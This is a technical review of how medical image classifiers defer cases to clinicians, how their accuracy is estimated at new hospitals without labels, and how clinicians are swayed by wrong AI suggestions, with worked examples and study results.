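Chow's rule compares the classifier's chance of error with a fixed penalty for deferring. When cases are deferred to a clinician, the clinician's chance of error on that case replaces the fixed penalty. Suppose the classifier gives its leading diagnosis a probability of 70% on one image and 90% on another, and clinicians are right on 65% of images like the first and 97% of images like the second. The router should leave the first image to the classifier and defer the second to a clinician. A confidence threshold cannot do this, because any threshold that defers the second image also defers the first.

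Training requires images with the true diagnosis $y$ and a clinician's own diagnosis $m$. Error counts are hard to minimize directly, so Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of classes, give it a softmax probability like the others, and minimize

$$-\log p_y - \mathbf{1}\{m = y\}\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

A higher probability for the true diagnosis reduces this loss. A higher probability of deferral also reduces it, but only if the clinician was right. Minimizing the loss provably leads to the best router, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

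Joint training also lets the classifier specialize. In one example, the clinician is always right about the larger of two patient groups, and the classifier is too simple to fit both. A classifier trained alone is fitted to all patients and does badly on both groups, while one trained with the router can be fitted mainly to the smaller group.

A frozen classifier can't specialize like this, so hospitals need the two-stage version, which trains only the router. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, give a loss for it:

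$$\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}\,\ell(r,x,0) + \sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\,\ell(r,x,j)$$

Option 0 keeps the classifier's answer, and option $j$ defers to clinician $j$. The penalty $\ell$ is large when the router gives an option a low score, and $c_j$ is the loss from deferring to clinician $j$, for example 1 if that clinician is wrong and 0 otherwise. The router therefore learns to favour the options that gave the right answer in similar cases. Whether it still chooses well at a new hospital depends on whether the classifier and the clinicians are about as reliable there.

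### Accuracy and workload in a new cohort

In an invented example, a router at the source keeps 700 of 1,000 cases for the classifier and defers 300 to clinicians. In the new cohort, it defers 600.

| | Source | New cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by the classifier | 700 | 400 |
| Correct among these | 665 (95%) | 360 (90%) |
| Deferred to clinicians | 300 | 600 |
| Correct among these | 240 (80%) | 510 (85%) |
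| Correct overall | 905 (90.5%) | 870 (87%) |

The clinicians' workload doubles, but the clinicians and classifier together still become less accurate. Clinicians score higher on the deferred cases than before, perhaps because these now include some easier ones, but not by enough to offset the classifier's loss of accuracy.

If the clinicians have time for only 300 cases, the other 300 must wait or go back to the classifier. If the classifier gets half of those right, overall accuracy would drop to 76.5%. It is therefore risky to plan staffing around a deferral rate measured at the source.

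The table also does not show whether deferral was worthwhile at the source. If the classifier would have been right on 60% of the 300 deferred cases, the clinicians added 60 correct answers, or one for every five cases they read, but they added none if it would have been right on 80%.

### Breast screening and tuberculosis

The largest tests of deferral use stored mammograms and the decisions that radiologists made at the time. CoDoC, developed mainly at Google and DeepMind, decides whether to use the output of a classifier that can't be modified or defer to a clinician. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, train it on past cases that each have a classifier score, a clinician's decision and a confirmed diagnosis. CoDoC estimates how the classifier and the clinician compare at each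 score, and defers cases in the score ranges where the clinician does better. It smooths the estimates because a small set of cases contains few cancers, and an unsmoothed threshold could depend on one or two of them.

In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Among 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer, this process had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. When CoDoC deferred to the same process, one setting gave a sensitivity of 71.0% and a specificity of 95.1%, and another gave 68.3% and 96.9%. The number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

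Dvijotham and colleagues also applied the unchanged classifier at a US screening centre that had supplied none of its training data, after retuning the router on 8,783 labelled examinations from the centre, including 139 with cancer. The classifier did worse there, but the classifier and router together still had a sensitivity 6.9 percentage points higher than the centre's single readers (95% interval 0.4 to 13.2), with radiologists reading about half the cases. At another setting, specificity was 3.2 points higher instead. Because the router was retuned, these results support local retuning but give no evidence about how an unchanged router would perform.

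In a test on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, CoDoC raised the specificity of three commercial programs by 1.7 to 5.0 points but did not improve the two most accurate ones. The researchers then allowed CoDoC up to ten separate score ranges for deferral and tuned it directly on the test cases, which should produce an unrealistically good result. Even then, the two programs showed almost no improvement. Both were already clearly better than the radiologists, and a radiologist's opinion would have helped in hardly any score range.

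A German study, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), gives more useful evidence on a rule carried over unchanged. It set two thresholds using mammograms from six screening sites and kept them for two other sites. The program classifies mammograms below the lower threshold as normal and raises a warning for those above the upper one. A radiologist decides on everything in between. Radiologists' past decisions guided the choice of thresholds, so the rule accounts for their accuracy, but only on average.

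| | Six original sites | Two new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist: sensitivity / specificity | 85.7% / 93.4% | 87.2% / 93.4% |
| Program alone | 84.2% / 89.5% | 84.6% / 91.3% |
| Program and radiologist | 89.7% / 93.8% | 89.8% / 94.3% |
| Correctly classified as normal without a radiologist | 60.7% | 63.0% |

At the new sites, the program alone was less accurate than a radiologist, but the two together were more accurate than either alone, and the workload stayed about the same. The thresholds still worked at these sites, but this was a mild test of distribution shift. All eight sites belonged to one national programme, and the program's AUC was slightly higher at the new sites (0.951) than at the original ones (0.944).

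Leibig and colleagues simulated the pairing of radiologists with the program and assumed that the radiologists would accept every warning and every automatic normal result. The study also excluded cancers that both original readers had missed, so classifying one of these as normal did not count against the program. The Berlin company Vara funded the study and employs several of its authors. Clinical trials would have to test whether such results hold in daily screening.

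### A router that can also offer AI guidance

The Oxford study by Sun and colleagues let the router keep the classifier's answer, ask a radiologist, or ask a radiologist who also sees the classifier's answer. The researchers describe the study as the first evaluation of learned deferral on real medical images with human annotations, although CoDoC had already used radiologists' recorded decisions.

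Their main dataset, Collab-CXR, contains 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI assistance in an earlier experiment. The researchers used the 14 findings for which the classifier also gave a prediction. They tried four kinds of router with different inputs, and repeated each test on 20 random splits of the data. The best router reached an accuracy of 97.5% while deferring 38.2% of cases. They then repeated the work on two larger collections:

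| | Collab-CXR | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Radiologist alone | 91.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Radiologist with AI guidance | 92.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Best router without the guidance option | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Best router with the guidance option | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, a simple neural network given only the name of the finding also reached 97.5%. Adding image features lowered this to 94.4%. A router that has only the name must make the same choice for a given finding on every X-ray, so it amounts to a list of 14 choices, such as "classifier for fractures, guided radiologist for effusions". Such a list can improve average accuracy, but it can't pick out the images on which the classifier is likely to be wrong. It would also make the same choices at a new hospital, however badly the classifier did there.

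The size of the gain is also puzzling. None of the three options exceeded 92.3% on average, so a list of 14 choices, one per finding, can reach 97.5% only if every option averages more than five points below the best option for each finding. Without the guidance option, the router gained nothing. Sun and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the router learned chance patterns in a small dataset. This explanation would be more convincing if the router had needed to learn more than 14 choices.

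In their simulations, based on Collab-CXR, guided radiologists' accuracy fell between that of the classifier and that of unguided radiologists for at least 86% of findings. If the real readings followed this pattern, guidance would rarely be the best option, and a list that chose between the classifier and an unguided radiologist should have captured most of the gain. The difference between the two routers may therefore come more from their training than from guidance.

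The study reports only accuracy, which can be high for a rare finding even if a reader misses most cases of it. A router could therefore gain accuracy by choosing whichever reader more often marks the finding as absent. Ruling this out would require data on sensitivity.

The human readings also differ from those in a hospital. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled their answers into a single artificial expert. Pooling evens out individual mistakes and prevents the router from learning which radiologists are better. A hospital that sent 38% of its cases to radiologists, with one reading each case, might not get the same accuracy.

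For CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, the unguided readings came from people, but the researchers simulated both the classifier and the guided radiologists by flipping correct answers at random, with a different error rate for each finding. The simulated errors did not depend on the image, so results on these datasets can't show whether a router recognizes difficult X-rays. The researchers also trained and tested each router within one dataset and did not test any router at a new hospital.

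### Routers for patient groups and several experts

A router could correct for a classifier's weakness on particular groups of patients by deferring more of their cases. CoDoC did this to some extent in Britain. Although it had no information about age, it deferred more cases from women over 70, for whom the classifier's specificity was well below the reader's. Together, the classifier and reader recovered much of the lost specificity but did not do better than the reader alone.

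*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) describes PecMan, a system that trains a separate final layer for each patient group, such as men and women, on top of a shared frozen encoder. A router then uses the image to choose one or more of these classifiers, a clinician, or both. PecMan requires the patient's group only during training.

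The researchers compared PecMan with eight other methods on skin images, mammograms and two chest X-ray collections. They plotted AUC against the share of cases handled without a clinician and measured the area under that curve. PecMan scored 97.6% on skin images and 92.9% on mammograms, compared with 95.9% and 92.1% for the next best method on each. It also had the highest score on all four datasets when the researchers penalized differences between groups.

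The researchers simulated the clinicians in this benchmark, with accuracies between 92% and 98%, and assumed that these clinicians made fewer errors than the basic classifier. The simulated errors were random, so within a patient group a clinician was as reliable on the classifier's hardest images as on its easiest. Real clinicians and classifiers often struggle with the same images, such as the subtle hip fractures in the Adelaide study, so deferral probably looks more useful in this benchmark than it would be in a clinic. The benchmark also doesn't include a move to a new hospital.

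*MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) measured deferral on cohorts where a frozen classifier's performance had dropped sharply. The classifier detects glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in retinal photographs, and was trained only on REFUGE, a Chinese cohort. For each image, a router can keep the classifier's answer or defer to one of up to 12 experts. It bases this choice on eight numbers, including the classifier's scores, the image quality, how unfamiliar the image looks and measurements of the optic nerve.

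| | REFUGE (China) | CHAKSU (India) | ORIGA (Singapore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 400 | 336 | 163 |
| Accuracy of the classifier alone | 88.2% | 73.2% | 49.1% |
| Deferred | 24.5% | 49.1% | 79.8% |
| Accuracy on cases not deferred | 99.7% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the pair | 97.5% | 95.8% | 92.6% |

The router appropriately deferred more often when the classifier performed worse. But it had been trained on 686 labelled images from CHAKSU and 325 from ORIGA, so it could learn how unreliable the classifier was on each dataset. A router that a hospital installs from elsewhere would not have been trained on that hospital's images.

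Most of the experts' decisions were simulated. Only CHAKSU came with diagnoses by individual ophthalmologists. For REFUGE, Zhan simulated diagnoses from experts' outlines of the optic nerve. For ORIGA, the Singapore cohort, the simulated experts' decisions were copied from similar images in the other two cohorts that had the same true diagnosis. The experts' accuracy therefore carried over to ORIGA by design, while the classifier's accuracy fell sharply.

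Accuracy rose, but sensitivity fell. Based on the published rates, the classifier alone missed 9 of the 133 glaucoma cases in the three test sets and raised 211 false alarms, while the pair missed 15 and raised 21. The classifier missed four cases in CHAKSU, and the router failed to defer three of them. The trade may still be worthwhile, since a missed case would have to be about 32 times as harmful as a false alarm to cancel the benefit. But deferral mostly corrected false alarms, so a hospital that wanted it to catch missed disease would gain little.

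### Moving a router to a new hospital

A router trained at the source can fail on the same new cases as the classifier, especially if the classifier's score is its only input. Suppose that at the source, the classifier is right in 97% of cases with a score above 0.9, and clinicians are right in 92% of them. The router learns to leave these cases to the classifier. At a new hospital, a shortcut produces high scores in healthy patients, and the classifier is right in only 75% of cases scoring above 0.9, while clinicians are still right in 92%. The router would still leave these cases to the classifier, which would make 100 errors in 400 cases, compared with 32 for clinicians.

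Measures of image quality and unfamiliarity could help, but the router has to learn how they relate to errors, and a source cohort may contain few unfamiliar images. A direct test would run a frozen classifier and a frozen router at a hospital where the classifier performs worse, using the decisions of clinicians who work there. None of the studies above did all of this. The thyroid policy in the previous section was frozen and became much less reliable on new images, but it had not been trained on radiologists' decisions.

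Two other systems provide partial evidence. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that grades liver fibrosis (scarring) by dividing scans between a network and a radiologist. Its Obuchowski index, a version of AUC for graded disease, was 0.92 on internal data and 0.87 and 0.86 on two outside sets. The system reduced the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%, but it adjusts itself to the new images, so it is not frozen. *DeferredSeg* (2026) tested deferral on prostate scans from a centre left out of training and reports more robust results, but the task was outlining the prostate pixel by pixel, not diagnosis.

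Clinicians' accuracy can also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) trains routers for chest X-rays with a simulated reader whose accuracy varies over the working week. A new hospital may also have less experienced readers, or readers who do worse once the router doubles their workload. CoDoC coped with some variation in reader accuracy. It improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every British reader whose decisions it had not trained on, but those readers all worked in the same screening programme.

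Retuning the router on local cases is the obvious remedy, but it requires clinicians' own diagnoses as well as the correct ones. Once a router is in use, clinicians no longer diagnose the cases it leaves to the classifier, so the hospital cannot tell whether they would have done better. To find out, it would have to ask clinicians to diagnose a random sample of those cases without seeing the classifier's answer, which would use up some of the time that deferral saves.

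## Estimating accuracy at a new site without labels

Retuning a router requires confirmed diagnoses, but a new hospital usually has images long before it has confirmed diagnoses for them. Several methods try to estimate a classifier's accuracy from the unlabelled images. They all start from labelled source cases and assume that something learned from those cases still holds at the new site.

### Average and thresholded confidence

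The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence. If a calibrated classifier has an average confidence of 85% on a hospital's images, about 85% of its predictions should be right. But classifiers are often overconfident on new data. In Sharma and Tapadiva's test on blood-cell images from new equipment, this estimate would have been about 35 percentage points too high.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts confident predictions instead of averaging. Suppose a hospital has the classifier's confidence on ten labelled source images and ten unlabelled images of its own:

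| | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 |
| New hospital | 0.98, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.78, 0.72, 0.68, 0.64, 0.60, 0.55 |

1. Measure accuracy at the source. Here the classifier was right on eight of the ten images.
2. Find a threshold that the same share of source images exceeds. Eight exceed 0.70.
3. Count the new images above that threshold. There are six, so the estimated accuracy is 60%.

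Average confidence would have given an estimate of 76%. ATC does not identify which four predictions are wrong, and the two source errors need not be the two least confident predictions. It assumes only that the share of cases above the threshold matches accuracy at both sites. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

Confident errors break this assumption. If a shortcut leads the classifier to flag healthy patients with a confidence of 0.95, each error raises the estimated accuracy.

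### Agreement between models

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compares pairs of networks by their agreement, the share of images on which both give the same answer. Calculating agreement requires no labels. The paper plots each pair's agreement on new data against its agreement on source data. When these points fell close to a straight line, the networks' accuracies, plotted the same way, usually fell close to nearly the same line.

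Suppose pairs of networks that agree on 90% of source images agree on 80% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 80% of source images agree on 65% of new ones. Each one-point difference in agreement on source images then corresponds to a 1.5-point difference on new ones. If accuracy follows the same line, a network that is 86% accurate on source images should be about 74% accurate on new ones. The researchers first transform the percentages, which makes the lines straighter. Where the pattern held, these estimates were off by at most 2 points on average.

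The pattern did not hold on Camelyon17, the tissue slides from a new hospital. A line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy there, and networks that were equally accurate at the source differed widely on the new slides. A line also explained only 23% of the variation in agreement, which can be measured without labels, so a hospital could at least have seen that the method was unreliable.

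A hospital with one closed product has no other model to compare it with. A hospital with a frozen encoder could train several small classifiers on it and compare them, but Baek and colleagues found matching lines only for neural networks, not for simpler models such as linear classifiers. The method may therefore not work for the small classifiers usually trained on a frozen encoder.

### Why every method needs an assumption

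The same unlabelled images are compatible with different diagnoses. Suppose a classifier either flags or passes each image, and images with the same result look alike. It flags 200 of 1,000 patients at the source but only 80 of 1,000 at a new hospital. The new hospital might have less disease, while images of diseased and healthy patients look the same as at the source. Or it might see fewer patients with suspicious images, while a flagged image is as likely to mean disease as at the source.

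| | Source | New hospital: less disease | New hospital: fewer suspicious images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged and diseased | 160 | 32 | 64 |
| Diseased but missed | 40 | 8 | 46 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| PPV | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 58% |

The hospital sees only the first row, which is the same in both cases. Accuracy is also almost the same, but in one case most alerts are wrong and in the other the classifier misses two-fifths of patients with the disease. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly in both cases. More generally, accuracy can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one relationship between images and diagnoses.

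Collecting more unlabeled images does not help. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* for conformal prediction sets that must include each diagnosis at a chosen rate among patients who have it. Two hospitals can have identical images, however many they collect, and still need different thresholds. A rule that works at both without labels must return unnecessarily large sets at one of them.

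### MOVAL

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, October 2026) describes MOVAL, a free tool that extends ATC and temperature scaling by fitting a separate setting for each class the classifier predicts. This matters when a classifier is more reliable on some classes than on others. For example, a classifier that is right on 99% of the 900 images it labels healthy and 60% of the 100 it labels diseased has an accuracy of 95.1%. If it labels 300 of 1,000 images diseased at a new hospital and each kind of prediction is as reliable as before, its accuracy drops to 87.3%. With separate settings, the estimate can reflect that drop.

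MOVAL also combines several confidence scores and estimates other measures. To estimate sensitivity, it adds up the probability of disease over the flagged images and divides by the sum over all images. If ten flagged images have a probability of 80% each and 90 unflagged images have 2% each, the estimate is 8 / 9.8, or 82%. If the true probability for the unflagged images is 5%, sensitivity is 8 / 12.5, or 64%, so a small error in the low probabilities has a large effect on the estimate.

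Li and colleagues report results from 6,572 test settings, which cover 449 separate shifts. They tested each shift on five measures, then repeated some tests with other training methods or less data. Of the shifts, 421 were artificial changes such as blur and noise, and 21 were real changes of site or scanner in tasks that involve outlining organs or lesions. Only seven were real shifts in medical classification, all of them collections of skin images from other institutions.

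On those seven, MOVAL's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the best existing method. This matches the 43% reduction in error that the researchers report for real-world classification. Part of the gain came from the choice of confidence score, since ATC with a different score and no separate settings was off by 4.9 points. The researchers chose a different combination of methods for each task, and if they used the test results to choose, the 3.9-point figure is too low.

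Sensitivity estimates were much worse, off by an average of 23 points per diagnosis, about the same as with existing methods. Two of the seven collections contain fewer than ten images of some diagnoses, so chance probably accounts for part of this error. Even so, a hospital could not rely on such an estimate to tell how many melanomas a classifier misses.

MOVAL is meant mainly for acquisition shift, such as a new scanner. Li and colleagues advise users to check that the labelling rules and the kinds of patients have not changed, which is hard for a hospital to confirm. The effects of a change in patients may also be harder to forecast. Stammel and colleagues found that a change in patients' sex affected their X-ray classifiers less, and less consistently, than a change of scanner did. For severe shifts, Li and colleagues recommend checking the estimate on a small labelled sample.

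### Pseudo-labels and the ranking of models

Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*, take a different approach, called SUDO. They give new images temporary labels and check whether those labels are useful:

1. Run the classifier on the new images and group them by score.
2. Label every image in one group as diseased, and add an equal number of source images known to be healthy.
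3. Train a simple second classifier to tell the two sets apart.
4. Test it on other labelled source images.
5. Repeat with the group labelled as healthy and source images known to be diseased, and subtract one result from the other.

If the second classifier has an AUC of 0.85 when the group is labeled diseased and 0.45 when it is labeled healthy, most of the group is probably diseased. If the AUCs are 0.66 and 0.64, the group is probably a mixture, and the original classifier's scores in that range are unreliable. But the new images have temporary labels while the source images have true ones, so the second classifier may learn to distinguish the scanners instead of the patients. Both AUCs could then be low even if the group is not a mixture.

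Kiyasseh and colleagues tested SUDO on 656 skin photographs from Stanford, where the AUC of two classifiers had fallen from 0.88 to 0.56 and from 0.92 to 0.67. The difference SUDO measures tracked the share of cancers in each score group, with an absolute correlation of at least 0.76. A summary of these differences also ranked the two classifiers correctly, although a random ranking would be right half the time. The better classifier had a summary score of 0.86 but an AUC of only 0.67, so the score is a poor guide to its accuracy. The researchers stress that the scores are for comparing models.

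In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (August 2026) used SUDO to rank six models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, all pretrained on images paired with text. They trained a small network on each frozen encoder with labelled images from one of three American collections, then ranked the six models on unlabelled images from PadChest, a Spanish collection. The rank correlation between SUDO's order and the true order was 0.943 for each of the three training collections.

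With six models, a rank correlation of 0.943 means that two neighbours in the ranking have swapped places. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders match the true one at least this well, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.56 to 0.99, and the three results are not independent because they share models and a target. One of the six was a general-purpose model with no medical training, which should be easy to rank last.

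Ranking the models by their AUC at the source required no target images and gave correlations of 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829. When the researchers used the models without training a small network, source AUC did better for two of the three sources. SUDO's advantage was clearest when few labelled source images were available for testing. With 100 images from the NIH collection, SUDO's average correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for source AUC.

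The researchers also selected PadChest images so that pneumonia was as common as in the source data. They say the method does not require this matching, but a hospital without labels could not do it. A change in disease rates can make label-free selection fail, as it did for the blood-cell encoders. A ranking also does not show whether the best model is good enough to use.

### Drift alarms

A drift alarm compares recent images, or the classifier's outputs for them, with a reference set and warns staff if they differ too much. A common version compares the distributions of output probabilities. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) instead uses coverage, the share of cases a selective classifier would answer.

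The alarm uses ten confidence thresholds set on source data, along with the lowest coverage to expect at each one. It checks a batch of new images against these limits. If 40% of source images exceed a threshold but only 11 of 50 new images do, coverage has fallen to 22%. The alarm averages such shortfalls over the ten thresholds and goes off if the result is statistically significant. With batches of 50 everyday photographs, the AUC for telling shifted batches from normal ones was above 0.9 for all three networks tested. A manufacturer could give hospitals the ten thresholds and limits without sharing any patient's images.

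Such an alarm could have caught a change like the Scottish software upgrade, after which a mammography program recalled far more women. It may also help meet the legal duties to monitor covered in a later section. But it does not measure harm. A new scanner can change the scores without causing more errors, and in a large enough batch even a trivial change is statistically significant. If doctors adopt a new definition of a disease, the classifier may make more errors on the same images without setting off any alarm. The coverage alarm also responds only to falling confidence, so it would miss a shortcut that makes the classifier more confident.

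### Labelling a local sample

The alternative is to have experts diagnose a random sample of the hospital's own cases. This requires no assumption about what changed, only that future patients resemble the sample. To estimate a sensitivity of about $p$ to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{0.05^2}$$

diseased cases. Healthy cases do not count towards $n$, so the total depends on how common the disease is:

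| Expected sensitivity | Diseased cases | Patients at 10% prevalence | Patients at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 139 | 1,390 | 13,900 |
| 80% | 246 | 2,460 | 24,600 |
| 70% | 323 | 3,230 | 32,300 |
| 50% | 385 | 3,850 | 38,500 |

For a rare disease, this is more than most hospitals can label. Doubling the margin of error to ten points cuts the number of diseased cases needed to a quarter, or 62 at a sensitivity of 80%. With only 20 diseased cases, the estimate would still be off by about 7 points on average, compared with 23 for MOVAL on the skin images.

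To estimate sensitivity, a hospital can also look for diseased patients in its biopsy or CT records instead of labelling thousands of healthy ones. This works because sensitivity, unlike PPV, does not depend on prevalence. To estimate PPV, the hospital should use a random sample of ordinary alerts, and 385 are enough for a margin of error of five percentage points. The main danger is that records omit patients whose disease nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss them too.

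Prediction sets need labelled cases of every diagnosis. Han and colleagues' procedure uses local cases to set the thresholds for these sets. For seven skin diagnoses, with a target of 90% coverage for each diagnosis and 95% confidence overall, it requires at least 54 labelled cases of each. If a diagnosis has fewer, the procedure includes it in every patient's set.

Kiyasseh and colleagues acknowledge that SUDO may be excessive when experts can label the new data with reasonable effort. Label-free methods are more useful for deciding when to label. A hospital could label one sample before it starts using a classifier and another whenever an alarm goes off. It could also label a small random sample at regular intervals to catch errors that no alarm can detect.

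## Experiments on clinicians who read with AI

Automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, could keep clinicians from noticing a classifier's errors in time to protect patients. Labelling a local sample shows how often the classifier errs, but not whether clinicians notice. Researchers measure the bias by controlling what clinicians see, often by giving them wrong advice on cases with a known diagnosis.

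### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

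| Radiologists | Rated correctly, correct suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

The gaps probably overstate the harm, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. Correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column, and the experiment did not measure how the radiologists performed without suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the figures do not apply directly to clinical practice, partly because the researchers simulated the AI.

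Some of the effect may come from advice in general. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

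AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 experiment led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, which used a commercial AI product. Ten readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 healthy cases it wrongly flagged, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

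Eye-tracking cameras showed that when the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on points in the image about 6% less often than without AI, and for about 4% less time. Such small changes probably explain little of the drop in sensitivity. Readers may have recalled fewer women when they had AI, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The product showed a score beside each mark, and low scores may have reassured readers. On one healthy mammogram with marks scored at 10% and 35%, the number of readers who marked something suspicious fell from six without AI to two with it.

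In another experiment, false alarms influenced less experienced radiologists more than experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes how nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without software. With the software, they looked at its marks before the original images. Half the scans contained a false alarm. The three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the false alarm's location in 19 of 30 ratings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 both times.

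The beginners also benefited most. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers had chosen the scans to study false alarms, so the experiment gives little information about aneurysms that the software misses. Many of the readers assumed that the software rarely missed any.

In breast screening, a second reader may catch few of the cancers that an AI misses. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared an AI and radiologists as first readers, each followed by a radiologist as second reader. As first readers, the AI and the average radiologist had almost the same sensitivity (83.6% and 84.3%). After the second reading, sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. The second readers may have relied on the AI's negative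 results, or they may have tended to miss the same cancers as the AI.

### When wrong advice changes a correct diagnosis

Some experiments compare each person's diagnosis with and without AI, because a clinician who agrees with a wrong prediction might have made the same mistake alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. The AI improved their estimates on average, but the experts abandoned correct first estimates after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not raise this rate, but it made the resulting errors larger.

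*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) shows why errors made with a model should be compared with the same pathologists' diagnoses without it. Pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with help from a model, which was wrong in 120 of them. Their final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of the 120, but in 81 of those 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the model. The other 12 changed from right to wrong. Across all the assisted diagnoses, 477 changed from wrong to right.

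Those 12 are still a large share of the correct diagnoses that the model could have changed, because the pathologists were right without help in at most 39 of the 120 cases. At least 31% of their correct diagnoses therefore changed to match the model's error. A new scanner could make a model fail on cases that pathologists find easy. If they would have been right without help in 90 of the 120 cases, the same rate would turn 28 correct diagnoses into wrong ones instead of 12.

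### Biased models and explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied errors tied to particular kinds of patients. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Each received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

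The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. According to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map with each prediction. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

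| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to recognize that bone density has no bearing on pneumonia and then discount the prediction. The heat maps reduced the harm by an estimated 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the experiment did not show that they helped, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit.

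An experiment with ordinary predictions also found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

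### How radiologists weigh AI predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied how 227 professional radiologists used a real model's predictions. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 Stanford patients, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The reference was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Collab-CXR, the dataset on which Sun and colleagues trained their routers, comes from this work.

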